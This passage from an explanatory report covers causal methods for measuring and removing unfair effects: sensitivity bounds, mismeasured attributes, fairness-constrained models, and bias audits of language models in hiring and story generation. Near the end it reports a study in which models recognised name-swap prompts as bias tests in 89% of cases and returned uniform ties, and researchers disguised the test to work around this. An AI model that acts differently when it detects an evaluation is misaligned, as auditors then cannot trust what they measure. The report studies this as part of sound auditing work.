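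If doctors treated only 20 of 100 equally sick patients in another group, the rate there would be between 11% and 22%. The two ranges don't overlap, so hidden confounding can't explain the inequity. But if only 30 of every 100 patients were needy, the ranges would be 0% to 100% and 0% to 67%. These overlap, so we couldn't tell whether there was inequity. Covariates can separate patients into subgroups with very high or very low need, where the ranges are narrower. Analysts can narrow them further by assuming a limit on the strength of hidden confounding.

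Byun and colleagues used this approach to study who received Paxlovid, a drug for COVID-19. They found a racial inequity that unobserved confounders only as strong as important recorded covariates could not explain. This conclusion assumes that patients with the same recorded traits had the same untreated risk before and after the drug arrived. A new variant or a vaccination campaign between the two periods could violate this assumption. The measure is a gap in access among patients who needed the drug. That gap could arise from where patients live or which clinic they use, so it is not by itself evidence that race affected doctors' decisions.

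### Why a robust null result means little

The usual sensitivity analysis measures how much hidden bias it would take to explain away an estimated effect. If the estimate is zero, there is nothing to explain away, so its robustness value is zero. It is then more useful to calculate how little bias could hide an effect large enough to matter. For police pushing Hispanic people against a wall, that amount was a level of discrimination in stops that two earlier studies had already suggested.

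Selection bias in a set of records would affect every analysis that uses them, so a null result can hold under many sets of controls and still be biased. Researchers often call such a result robust. Fryer, for example, describes the finding on shootings as remarkably robust across specifications and subsets of the data, but all of those analyses use the same records.

The Houston comparison is vulnerable in this way. To find encounters in which police might have fired but did not, Fryer sampled arrests for offences such as resisting arrest, evading arrest and assaulting an officer. Suppose police shoot at 10 white people and arrest 90 others for such offences, and shoot at 12 Black people and arrest 138 others. Suppose also that 50 of those 138 arrests are on flimsy charges that a white person would not have faced. The recorded shooting rate is then 10% for white people and 8% for Black people.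 Without the flimsy arrests, the Black rate would be 12 out of 100, or 12%. More controls in the regression would help only if they identified the flimsy charges.

The Houston estimate is also imprecise, so its lack of statistical significance is weak evidence that the effect is zero.

### Misrecorded and missing attributes

The protected attribute itself can be wrong in the records. In the New York data, the officer recorded the person's race on a form after the stop. If the cause of interest is the officer's perception, this entry is close to the right measure, although the officer may have learned more about the person by then. Leavitt and colleagues instead define race as the civilian's racial status before the encounter, because discrimination in stops has to be defined for people who were never stopped and so have no form. They treat the officer's entry as a proxy for that status and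 set aside errors in it.

Such errors can matter even if they are random. Suppose that 10% of each group in the hiring records appear as members of the other group, regardless of region or hiring:

| Comparison | Correct records | 10% misrecorded |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | −0.30 | −0.24 |
| Gap in the North | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Gap in the South | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| Average causal effect | −0.15 | −0.10 |

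Misrecording group membership shrinks the raw gap by a fifth and the adjusted effect by a third. Adjusting for region makes the error worse because each region is mostly one group. In the South, 40 of the 130 people recorded as protected are really outsiders, compared with 50 of 500 across both regions. Covariates that predict the group almost perfectly would increase the error further.

Errors in recorded race that depend on the outcome can create a gap where none exists. Suppose police stop 1,000 minority and 1,000 white people and use force on 200 in each group. If officers record 20 of those 200 white people as minorities, the recorded rates of force become 220/1,020 for minorities and 180/980 for white people. The gap is 3.2 percentage points, larger than the 2.3 points in the New York data. An analyst can look for such errors by comparing the race on the forms with another source, such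 as self-reported race.

When the attribute is missing for some people, dropping them is another form of selection. This does not bias the comparison if, within each group and at each combination of confounder values, whether the attribute is missing is unrelated to the outcome. Otherwise, the analyst can still calculate how much the missing entries could change the result. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 job applicants did not state their group, and 49 of those 100 got jobs. Among the rest, the employer hired 153 of 450 protected applicants and 288 of 450 others. If all 49 hired applicants belonged to the protected group and the other 51 did not, the raw gap would be −0.17. If the reverse were true, it would be −0.37.

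That range is 20 points wide even though only a tenth of the entries are missing. Guessing the missing entries from surnames and addresses would give a single estimate instead, but the errors in the guesses would probably be related to where people live. If neighbourhood also affects the outcome, those errors could bias the estimate in either direction.

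## Can a model be trained to have no unfair effect?

The employers, police and admissions officers in the earlier examples had already made their decisions, so an analyst could only measure the effect of group membership on those decisions. Someone who trains a model to make decisions can also require that group membership have little or no estimated effect on the model's predictions. Ordinary training chooses the coefficients that minimise prediction error. The requirement can be added as a constraint, which rules out all coefficients that violate it, or as a penalty, which adds the size of the violation, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the error.

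Suppose a model learns from the constructed employer's records to predict who gets a job, and birth region is the only confounder. These are the predictions with the smallest squared error under four rules:

| Rule | North, protected | North, others | South, protected | South, others | Added mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 40% | 50% | 70% | 0 |
| Raw gap must be zero | 45% | 25% | 65% | 55% | 0.0225 |
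| Average causal effect must be zero | 33% | 28% | 62% | 67% | 0.0036 |
| Model can't use membership | 32% | 32% | 66% | 66% | 0.0040 |

The raw-gap rule overcorrects because it also removes the part of the gap that came from region. Under this rule, membership in the protected group raises an applicant's predicted chance by 20 points in the North and 10 in the South. The average-effect rule changes the predictions less, but it leaves protected applicants with a 5-point advantage in the North and a 5-point disadvantage in the South, which cancel out in the average.

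### Setting a weighted effect to zero

Ogura and Takeda call their method FairCEE, for "fair prediction using causal effect estimators". Their model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results, and group membership is not one of the features. They apply inverse probability weighting to the model's predictions instead of to the recorded outcomes. The weighted average of a sum is the sum of the weighted averages, so the estimated effect of membership on the predictions is

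c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + …,

where wⱼ is the coefficient on feature j and cⱼ is the weighted gap between the groups in that feature. The designer can calculate every cⱼ before training. Setting the sum to zero is then a single linear equation in the coefficients, and the training problem stays convex, meaning that an algorithm cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

Correct weights balance the confounders, so their cⱼ are close to zero and the constraint barely restricts their coefficients. It mainly restricts the coefficients of features that still differ between the groups after weighting, such as mediators. A raw-gap constraint has the same form but uses unweighted gaps, so it also restricts the coefficients of confounders.

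For regression, Ogura and Takeda solve the problem with a Lagrange multiplier. Let X be the table of features, ŵ the ordinary regression coefficients, c the list of weighted gaps and G = (XᵀX)⁻¹. The solution is

w* = ŵ − [cᵀŵ / (cᵀGc)] × Gc.

Here cᵀŵ is the effect of membership on the unconstrained predictions, and the formula changes the coefficients just enough to cancel it. Classification has no such formula, so the algorithm alternates between reducing the error and moving the coefficients back to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. The constraint there applies to the predicted log odds, so membership can still affect the average predicted probability or the final yes-or-no decisions.

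Ogura and Takeda compared FairCEE with a method by Calders and colleagues that sets the raw gap to zero within each propensity stratum. In the three difficult simulations described earlier, the doubly robust version of FairCEE had both a smaller prediction error and a smaller remaining effect. The results on real data were less clear:

| Data | Weighted version compared with stratification | Doubly robust version compared with stratification |
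|---|---|---|
| Crime rates in 1,994 communities, grouped by race | Larger error, larger raw gap | Smaller error, larger raw gap |
| COMPAS, 5,855 people, grouped by race | Smaller error, larger raw gap | Larger raw gap |
| Adult, 30,162 people, grouped by sex | Smaller error, smaller raw gap | Smaller error, smaller raw gap |

A larger raw gap is not necessarily worse, since confounders may account for it. Ogura and Takeda say they can't tell which method is better on the first two data sets. For the same reason, the smaller gap on Adult is weak evidence of a smaller effect. They also ran each real-data comparison only once.

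### Does it always beat a raw-gap constraint?

Ogura and Takeda offer a proof that the weighted constraint never gives a larger training error than the raw-gap constraint, provided the estimated effect on the labels has the same sign as the raw gap and is no larger. (Labels are the recorded outcomes that the model learns to predict.) Let y be the list of labels and h the list of weights whose product with y, hᵀy, is the estimated effect. Their proof takes the smallest possible squared error under the constraint to be

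(hᵀy)² / ‖h‖².

This can't be right in general, because it would make the error zero whenever the labels contained no effect, however noisy they were. For the hiring records it gives a mean squared error of 0.0036, which is only the added error in the table. The unconstrained predictions already have an error of 0.2170, so the correct total is 0.2206.

The correct formula takes three steps.

1. Let ŷ be the predictions of the unconstrained regression. Its errors are uncorrelated with every feature, so any other coefficients w give a squared error of ‖y − ŷ‖² + ‖ŷ − Xw‖².
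2. Regress h on the features and call the fitted values h̃. Then hᵀXw = h̃ᵀXw for every w, so the constraint requires h̃ᵀXw = 0.
3. The distance from ŷ to the nearest predictions that satisfy this is |h̃ᵀŷ| / ‖h̃‖.

The smallest squared error is therefore

‖y − ŷ‖² + (h̃ᵀŷ)² / ‖h̃‖².

Replacing h with h̃ spoils the comparison. The proof relies on h being at least as long as the corresponding list for the raw gap, but successful weighting makes h̃ short by removing most differences in the features. Leaving out the first term does not by itself spoil the comparison, because that term is the same under both constraints.

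The theorem can then fail. Suppose an employer hires 20% of northerners who fail a test, and the hiring rate is 30 percentage points higher for those who pass and 20 points higher for southerners. As before, 80% of the protected group and 20% of the others are northerners. Membership in the protected group lowers the pass rate from 90% to 60% in the North and from 40% to 10% in the South. The raw gap in hiring is −12 points and the average causal effect is −9, so the theorem's condition holds. Half of each group passes, so region is the only feature with a raw gap, and the raw-gap constraint removes it from the model. The weighted constraint removes the test, which is the only feature with a weighted gap. The test is the better predictor, so the weighted constraint adds 0.020 to the mean squared error, while the raw-gap constraint adds only 0.009.

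The theorem survives if the model can make a separate prediction for each combination of group and confounder values, because h̃ then equals h. Nabi, Hejazi and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical learning for constrained functional parameters in infinite-dimensional models*, derive the best predictor in this case, and their solution implies an added error of

(average causal effect)² / E[1/e(Z) + 1/(1 − e(Z))].

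The formula for the raw-gap constraint uses the raw gap in place of the effect and the protected group's overall share in place of e(Z). The second substitution makes the denominator smaller or leaves it unchanged. In the hiring example, the result is 0.15²/6.25 = 0.0036 for the effect constraint and 0.30²/4 = 0.0225 for the raw-gap constraint. This version of the theorem does not cover FairCEE's linear models because they leave out group membership.

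A companion theorem for the stratified method uses the same faulty formula. Ogura and Takeda note that with as many strata as features, the stratified method can set every coefficient to zero. Those coefficients also satisfy the raw-gap constraint, so the raw-gap constraint can't then give a larger error than the stratified method.

### A doubly robust constraint with the wrong outcome models

The doubly robust version of FairCEE has a separate problem because Ogura and Takeda fit its outcome models to the labels. To estimate the effect of membership on the predictions, these models should instead describe the average prediction in each group given the confounders.

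This does no harm in large samples if the propensity scores are right. If they are wrong, the constraint relies on the outcome models, and a correct model of the labels also describes the predictions only if labels and predictions match on average. But the constraint is meant to make predictions differ from labels that contain an unfair effect, so the usual guarantee is lost.

Suppose a designer gives every applicant in the hiring records a propensity score of 0.5 but models the labels correctly. The constraint then requires the raw gap in predictions to be −0.15. A model that gave protected applicants a 41.5% chance and everyone else 56.5% would satisfy it, even though membership lowers each prediction by 15 points. The constraint would also rule out the model in the last row of the first table, where membership has no effect on predictions.

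Fitting the outcome models to the predictions would restore double robustness. If these models are linear regressions, their fitted values are linear in the predictions, so the problem would remain convex.

Nabi and colleagues avoid the difficulty when the predictor uses only membership and confounders. The designer can then calculate each person's prediction under both values of membership and average the differences without weights. Propensity scores only determine how the correction is spread over people. In their simulations, wrong models made the predictions less accurate but left the constraint well controlled. With propensity scores of 0.5 in the hiring example, the effect would still be zero, but the added error would rise from 0.0036 to 0.0056.

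### A penalty on direct effects

Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou (2020), in *Counterfactual fairness: removing direct effects through regularization*, use a penalty and aim only at the direct effect. Despite the title, their standard differs from that of Kusner and colleagues, because it permits any effect through covariates that the designer considers fair, such as income in a credit decision. Training minimises

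(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × penalty.

The model doesn't take membership as an input, but it can still learn the direct effect through other features that predict membership. If "region" in the hiring records means a residence that landlords control, a model without membership gives northerners a 32% chance of being hired and southerners 66%. Averaging the two groups' hiring rates in each region gives 35% and 60%. The model's gap is wider because a southern address also makes it more likely that the applicant is not in the protected group.

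Di Stefano and colleagues try to remove this extra gap as follows:

1. Estimate the propensity score, b, from the covariates.
2. Regress the labels on b and membership, then split the estimated direct effect equally between the groups to obtain a fair target.
3. At every training step, regress the model's current predictions on b and membership.
4. Penalise any remaining coefficient on membership, and any slope on b that is steeper than the target's.

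Using b instead of all the covariates saves computation, but it requires the direct effect to be about the same for everyone with the same b. The method also assumes no confounding and sufficient overlap.

In simulated data, stronger penalties drove the coefficients on pure proxies for membership towards zero and left the legitimate features with their true relative importance. A penalty on the raw gap distorted those coefficients. The real data were the Adult records and 71,809 credit customers, whom Di Stefano and colleagues divided into people over 50 and younger people. The table shows accuracy for Adult and precision for credit, as λ rose from 0 to 0.975:

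| Data and model | Accuracy or precision | Raw gap in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, boosted trees | 0.85 to 0.83 | 0.10 to 0.06 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.82 to 0.81 | 0.09 to 0.07 |
| Credit, boosted trees | 0.96 to 0.89 | 0.28 to 0.09 |
| Credit, logistic regression | 0.86 to 0.85 | 0.05 to 0.04 |

The boosted credit model lost precision, which here is the share of approved customers who do not default, so the default rate among approved customers rose from 4% to 11%. Di Stefano and colleagues describe the losses in performance as small, which is hard to accept for this model.

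The penalty can also miss a direct effect altogether, because step 4 ignores slopes that are too shallow. Suppose the invented firm where women had better appraisals but got less credit for them employs equal numbers of men and women. A model that uses only appraisals gives people with strong ones a 47% chance of promotion, while the fair target is 50%. Strong appraisals are more common among women, so the slope on b is too shallow. The penalty is therefore zero at every λ, and the model keeps undervaluing strong appraisals.

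### Path-specific constraints for individuals

Nabi and Shpitser's approach constrains the average effect along the paths that the designer considers unfair. *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues, 2021; first released in 2020) aims to protect each person. Its example is hiring for a physically demanding job, where it is fair for sex to affect the decision through physical strength, but unfair for it to do so directly or through the number of children an applicant has.

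They define the probability of individual unfairness as the chance that a person's decision would differ if their sex changed along the unfair paths only. Records can't reveal this probability, but if p₁ and p₀ are the shares of people the model would approve under the two settings, it is at most

2 × [p₁(1 − p₀) + p₀(1 − p₁)].

Chikahara and colleagues estimate p₁ and p₀ by inverse probability weighting and penalise this upper bound. Their method assumes nothing about how a person's two potential decisions are related, whereas an earlier method for individuals assumed that each variable equals a function of its causes plus separate noise.

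The method loses a lot of accuracy. The bound is close to zero only if the model approves almost everyone or almost no one. A model that approved a quarter of people without regard to sex would have a true probability of zero but a bound of 0.75. On the Adult data, the method was 75.2% accurate, compared with 81.2% for the average constraint and 83.2% for an unconstrained model. About three quarters of the people in these data earn $50,000 or less, so predicting a low income for everyone would be about as accurate as the method.

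### Policies that every decision-maker could improve on

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, object to causal constraints because of the decisions these constraints produce. They imagine a college with limited places and decision-makers who all want more graduates. The decision-makers value racial diversity to different degrees, but none dislikes it. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if every decision-maker prefers some other policy that stays within the limit on places.

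The decision-makers rank applicants of the same race identically and disagree only about how many to admit from each group. An efficient policy must therefore admit the highest-ranked applicants in each group, though the cut-off may differ between groups. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that for almost every distribution of applicants, no such policy satisfies path-specific fairness, which includes counterfactual fairness as a special case. They prove the same for two other causal criteria, which compare admission rates among people with the same potential outcomes. In their simulation of 100,000 applicants, the best policies under these constraints produced fewer graduates and a less diverse class than a feasible alternative.

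The second result is more extreme: the college must hold a lottery in which every applicant has the same chance of admission. This follows if fairness must hold for every combination of race and test score, and if an applicant with any score might have had any other score if their race were different. Fairness then requires the highest chance of admission that any applicant has to equal the average chance of the people that applicant might have been in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if all of those people have the maximum chance too, and applying the condition again extends this to everyone. If the college also recorded age, and race did not affect age, it could admit people by age but not by test score.

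The lottery result does not apply when changing race shifts every score by the same constant, as changing sex did under the interview penalty discussed earlier. But if the correlation ρ between a person's score as a woman and as a man were even slightly below 1, only a lottery would satisfy this version of the standard. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect constant shifts to be rare.

The Pareto theorem also requires the value of admitting an applicant to vary continuously, without many people tied at the same value. For path-specific fairness, the requirement must hold separately for at least two types of applicant, so the theorem does not cover a single average constraint like FairCEE's. With two groups, there are two cut-offs to choose, and the budget and one average constraint may be enough to determine them.

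A defender of causal constraints can also reject the standard of comparison. "Every decision-maker" means everyone who judges a policy by graduation and diversity alone. That excludes applicants who would lose their places and anyone who objects in principle to different cut-offs by race. The policies that do better on those two measures generally use such cut-offs, which American colleges could hardly adopt openly after the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against Harvard. The objection is therefore strong against someone who wants causal constraints to improve outcomes for a disadvantaged group, but weaker against someone who thinks race should not affect decisions even if that makes outcomes somewhat worse.

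Nilforoshan and colleagues would instead include the value of diversity in the objective and drop the constraint. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2023), in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, also prefer to change the objective. In their example, an employer uses application material to choose hires who will maximise future output, which depends on hours worked. Parental leave reduces hours, so the employer gains by guessing who will take it. Leave comes after the application and can't affect it, so every hiring policy passes the usual causal tests, including one that rejects likely parents. Jørgensen and colleagues would adjust the measure of hours so that an employer who knew the quality of a person's work would gain nothing by also knowing about leave. This requires a judgement about which features are essential, much as path-specific methods require a judgement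 about paths.

### Work from 2024 to 2026

*Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) divides the accuracy lost to a fairness constraint among causal paths. For each path, it compares the accuracy lost with the reduction in the gap between groups. On real data, fairness and accuracy almost always conflicted. What the lost accuracy means depends on the labels. In the hiring example, the "error" that a constraint adds is disagreement with an employer who discriminates, but a bank that predicts repayment less accurately loses money.

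Designers can also adjust a finished model. *CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) runs a model twice for each person, once with each value of the protected attribute, and averages the two predictions. Across three data sets and three types of model, this reduced the raw gap by up to 38% and kept accuracy within half a percentage point of the original. In the hiring example, the averaged prediction is 35% in the North and 60% in the South, and a raw gap of −0.15 remains. The method changes the recorded attribute but not the features that the attribute influences. Membership therefore no longer affects the predictions if region is a birthplace, but the remaining −0.15 is still an effect of membership if landlords control where people live.

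These methods make it easier to impose a constraint, but not to choose the right one. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to infer causal diagrams from the Adult data, then generated new records from two that fitted equally well. Gender influenced occupation in the first diagram, and occupation influenced gender in the second. With records from the first, dropping working hours and marital status from a model widened the gap in true positive rates by 0.15. With records from the second, dropping features narrowed the gap in every case, by up to 0.13. Occupation could not plausibly influence gender if gender means sex from birth, but the algorithm could not rule this out from the data.

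## How are these effects measured in language models?

When a language model scores job applicants, an auditor can submit the same résumé twice, changing only the applicant's stated sex or race, and record both scores. This is impossible with an employer's old files. If the model's output is deterministic, the auditor sees both potential outcomes. If it varies randomly, the auditor can repeat each request and average the scores. The auditor doesn't need to adjust for confounders, because the auditor assigns the attribute to each résumé. As in résumé experiments on employers, the cause is the perceived attribute.

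Swapping names measures only the direct effect on the output. Suppose a model gives every résumé 50 points, adds 10 for a master's degree and adds 2 if the name suggests the protected group. If 20% of protected applicants and 40% of the others have a master's degree, both groups average 54. Swapping names shows a 2-point advantage for the protected group, but the group averages are equal because the protected group loses 2 points on average by having fewer degrees. Whether that loss is an effect of the protected attribute depends on why the groups differ in degrees. If parental wealth explains half of the difference, one point is spurious and the other is an indirect effect. The model's scores are the same whatever the reason, so more queries would not help, and the auditor needs population records and a causal diagram.

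### Swapping names

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the name experiment on 14 models. They made 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles that differed only in having a distinctively Black or white name, and asked whether to advance each applicant to a phone screen. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. That is an advantage for white names of

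(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points.

The 13 later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names. The largest gap was 3.0 points, for Llama-3.1-8B.

### PopResume

To study the effects that run through qualifications, Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, built résumés whose contents vary with sex and race roughly as they do in the American workforce:

1. They sampled employed people aged 18 to 44 from the 2023 American Community Survey, with their sex, race, age, state and education.
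2. They predicted each person's years of work experience from a long-running household survey and added random variation.
3. They drew a first name from Social Security records for the person's sex and age, and a surname from census records for the person's race.
4. Fixed rules turned each profile into a résumé with fictional schools and employers.

One study produced 60,884 résumés for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. Four language models scored the text from 0 to 100 against a job description. Four models that accept images scored pictures of the résumés, with and without a synthetic photo of the applicant.

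Yu and colleagues divide the mediators into qualifications (education and experience), which they treat as a business necessity, and proxies (name and state), which they do not. Separating the two requires averages such as the score people would get if the model treated them as men and they had men's qualifications but women's names and states:

Σ E[Y | man, q, r, z] × P(q | man, r, z) × P(r | woman, z) × P(z),

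where q stands for qualifications, r for proxies and z for race and age. They estimate each average with a doubly robust formula and five-part cross-fitting. Since the effect of qualifications can depend on whether the proxies are men's or women's, they calculate it both ways and take the mean.

These are the results for accountants, as men's scores minus women's. The last column adds the direct and proxy effects.

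| Model | Total | Direct | Proxies | Qualifications | Direct plus proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.3 | +3.4 | −3.0 | +2.0 | +0.3 |
| Mistral-7B | +2.4 | +1.0 | +1.5 | −0.1 | +2.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +1.2 | +2.2 | −2.6 | +1.6 | −0.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | +1.1 | +5.3 | −6.2 | +2.0 | −1.0 |

Yu and colleagues found a significant direct effect of sex in 49 of the 80 tests without photos, which is puzzling because the true direct effect should be zero. None of these résumés states the applicant's sex, and the rules that generate them don't use it once the name, state, education and experience are fixed, so the model can respond to sex only through these mediators. Yu and colleagues attribute the direct effects to models inferring sex from names or education, but in their diagram an inference from a name belongs to the proxy path.

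A likelier explanation is that the estimator used coarse mediators, with first names sorted into male-typical, female-typical and neutral, and education into three levels. A man in the female-typical class probably has a name that a fair number of men share, while most women in that class do not. Comparing these men and women therefore still involves different names, and the resulting difference appears as a direct effect. Such men are also rare, so overlap is weak. That would explain why several direct and proxy effects in the table are large and nearly cancel. The sum of the direct and proxy effects is more trustworthy than either one alone.

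Photos make a real direct effect possible. When Yu and colleagues added them, the direct effect grew noticeably in 8 of 20 comparisons. In the most extreme case, when InternVL2-8B scored construction labourers, the direct effect in favour of men rose from 0.1 to 7.4 points.

### Where the two tests disagree

For software developers, GPT-4o-mini gave men and women almost the same scores, with a total effect of −0.03. Qualifications favoured men by 1.6 points, while the direct and proxy effects together favoured women by 1.7, so an auditor who looked only at the total would miss both differences. Yu and colleagues did not swap names, but a swap on these résumés would presumably find an advantage for women of about 1.7 points, since men and women differ little in which states they live in.

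Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names more than any other model in the phone-screen test. Among accountants in PopResume, its direct and proxy effects of race favoured non-white applicants by 1.8 points, in line with the name swap. But the effect through qualifications favoured white applicants by 2.4 points, so the total effect favoured white applicants by 0.7. An employer who relied on the name swap would expect this model to help minority applicants, but it would score them lower on average.

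That comparison is rough because Gao and colleagues asked for yes-or-no decisions on Black and white applicants, while PopResume uses scores and groups all non-white applicants together. PopResume also assigns first names without regard to race, so surnames are the main cue to an applicant's race. In the other four occupations, Llama's direct and proxy effects of race added up to between −0.04 and +0.30, so the agreement for accountants may be a coincidence.

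A separate weakness of the qualification effects is that the sample, like payroll data, includes only people who already work in each occupation. If women need better qualifications than men to become software developers, for example, the estimated effect through qualifications will be wrong for a real applicant pool.

### Bias in generated text

A model that writes about people invents more than the outcome. Asked for a story about a 24-year-old white woman that mentions her education, income and marijuana use, it supplies the mediators as well. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, therefore replaces real data with generated data in three steps:

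| Step | Taken from a real survey | Generated by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attribute, confounders, mediators | Outcome |
| 2 | Attribute, confounders | Mediators, outcome |
| 3 | Nothing | Everything |

He estimates the direct, indirect and spurious effects in the survey and again after each step. The changes between steps add up to the total difference between the model and the survey. For example, if a direct effect differs from the survey's at step 1, the difference comes from how the model generates the outcome, because all the other data are still real.

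Plečko applied this to ten open-weight models and three American surveys from 2023, with 8,192 people from each. A second language model read the stories and recorded each variable, agreeing with a human reader in 96% of the cases that the human could decide. The effects in the surveys themselves, in percentage points with 95% margins, were:

| Comparison and outcome | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
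|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic people with white people, monthly marijuana use | −3.8 ± 1.8 | 0.2 ± 0.7 | 1.8 ± 1.0 |
| Black or Hispanic people with white people, diabetes | 5.7 ± 2.0 | 2.7 ± 1.3 | −5.2 ± 1.3 |
| Women with men, income below $50,000 | 10.4 ± 1.9 | 0.3 ± 1.3 | 0.5 ± 2.7 |

Gemma 3 27B reversed the direct effect of race on marijuana use found in the survey. When it generated education, income and marijuana use for real combinations of race, age and sex, the direct effect was +4.3 ± 2.9, so minority characters in its stories were more likely to use marijuana than white characters with the same age, sex, education and income. Qwen 3.5 27B erred in the other direction on diabetes. When it generated all the variables, the direct effect was −1.8 and the indirect effect was −6.3, as if white people were at greater risk.

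Across 27 comparisons per model, the models reversed 7% to 44% of the effects and exaggerated 15% to 44%. These percentages are less informative than they seem, because three of the nine survey effects are indistinguishable from zero, and even a small error can count as reversing or exaggerating an effect that small.

Step 2 is partly an experiment, since the auditor sets race, age and sex and can see how the generated education and income change. The split between direct and indirect effects is less reliable. If a model makes a character a musician, that could both lower her income and make marijuana use more likely. Her occupation would then be an unrecorded confounder of the mediator (income) and the outcome (marijuana use), much like preparation in the university example.

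### Removing chosen effects from a profile

Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, move from measuring effects to removing them. In their example, an analyst needs invented applicants to test an employment-support service. She supplies a sex and an age, such as a 40-year-old recorded as female, and asks for a story that includes education, employment status and salary. She accepts that sex may affect salary through education, but no other way:

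| Path | Decision |
|---|---|
| Sex → salary | Remove |
| Sex → employment → salary | Remove |
| Sex → education → salary | Keep |
| Sex → education → employment → salary | Keep |

The method has five steps.

1. A language model identifies the variables in the request and which of them already have values.
2. A statistical model learns how these variables are distributed together in population records.
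3. The analyst takes a causal diagram from a library or approves one that a language model proposes.
4. The analyst chooses which effects to remove, and a program alters the records to match.
5. The program draws a profile from the altered records, and the language model writes a story containing exactly those values.

Step 4 works by rank. Suppose a woman in the records has a bachelor's degree and earns more than 60% of women with her age, education and employment status. The program keeps her degree the same. It replaces her employment status with the one at her rank among men of her age with a bachelor's degree. It then gives her a salary higher than that of 60% of men with her age, degree and new employment status. This assumes that people would keep their rank if their sex were different, which is the untestable assumption that ρ = 1 from the interview example.

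The analyst can also reverse the request, supplying a 40-year-old's degree, full-time job and salary of $52,000 and asking for the person's sex. If she has removed every effect of sex on the other variables, the altered population is

P(a, z, y) = P(a, z) × P(y | A = 0, z),

where A = 0 means male, z is age and y is the rest of the profile. The second factor doesn't contain a, so it cancels when one conditions on z and y, leaving P(a | z). The generated sex then depends on age alone, and a high salary no longer makes the applicant more likely to be a man.

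### Tests with four models

Okanović and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, Llama 3-8B, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4-31B on three surveys and a synthetic population with known effects. They first checked whether stories could reproduce the gaps in the reference data. For final outcomes such as salary, Llama 3-8B was off by an average of 4.1 percentage points with a plain prompt, 12.4 when the prompt included the correct probabilities, and 0.6 with the new method. When they removed all effects, the average gap in final outcomes fell from 6.6 points to 0.5.

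All four models gave similar results, but this is little evidence about the models themselves, because the program chooses the values and the model only writes them into a story. A separate annotating model recovered the chosen values from the stories at least 98.7% of the time. The tests therefore show mainly that the program alters records as intended. The language model still supplies any details the program doesn't specify. In one published story, the program specified a woman over 60 who works part-time, and the model made her a library assistant who enjoys gardening. The tests don't measure whether such details follow stereotypes.

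Okanović and colleagues used only the synthetic population to test the option of keeping the paths through education. When they removed all other effects, the gap in low salaries fell from 9.3 to 4.2 points, which is plausible because part of the gap was meant to stay. Removing single effects worked less well. The direct effect should have disappeared but fell only from 6.7 to 2.3 points. The indirect effect should have shrunk but not disappeared, because in this population sex also affects salary through employment alone, yet it rose from 7.0 to 7.3 points.

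### What the diagrams leave out

All three methods rely on the standard fairness model, so they assume that no unrecorded factor links the mediators to the attribute or the outcome. Yu and colleagues treat age and race as confounders of sex, and age and sex as confounders of race. Plečko uses the same confounders and adds region in the income survey. None of the race diagrams includes parental wealth, so the estimated effect of race through education also includes any contribution from parental wealth. In the income diagram, as in FairMind's first census analysis, the "direct" effect of sex includes any effect through occupation.

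Causally Fair Generation also needs the order of the mediators, since each may affect the later ones. Okanović and colleagues asked five models to propose diagrams for 12 cases. ChatGPT 6 Astra matched the reference exactly in 85% of attempts, and the best open-weight model in 60%. For the income survey, Astra always placed type of employer before weekly hours, while the reference places it after. Both orders are plausible, but the choice matters to an analyst who wants to permit only the paths through working hours.

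### Recognised tests and other cues

Results from a prompt experiment apply to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of the 36 planned comparisons between names was significant after correction for multiple testing. But when the models ranked identical applications under different names, they returned a tie every time. When asked afterwards, they described the request as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. The models also returned ties when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties are not evidence that the models were hiding a racial preference.

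Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the test by varying the applicants' quality, after which the models gave that description unprompted only 2% of the time. In hiring, the disguised rankings ruled out a penalty for Black names larger than about 0.05 positions. Being listed first raised an applicant's ranking by 0.11 positions. Rewording the prompt seemed to lower the ratings of Black-named applicants by 0.32 points, but the names had been attached to different applications. For the same applications, the difference was 0.01 points.

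Names are also a narrow cue. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) audited six open-weight models and identified the explicit demographic label as the main cause of the differences in scores. Results from prompts that state "female" may therefore not apply to résumés that only imply the applicant's gender.

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) varied several cues at once on 2,484 résumés. Male versions had a male name, title and pronouns, plus words such as "decisive", while female versions had words such as "empathetic". All five models gave the male versions higher salary estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Keita and colleagues then varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns for four models, each acting as two kinds of recruiter. Masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model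 and recruiter, but a male name, title and pronouns did so in only four.

Every version stated the applicant's gender, so the wording probably mattered in itself rather than as a clue to gender. Wording could matter in both ways in a résumé that omits name, title and pronouns, but this experiment did not include one. PopResume can't test this either, because its résumés all include names and contain none of the memberships, hobbies or personal writing style from which a model might infer a real applicant's sex or race.
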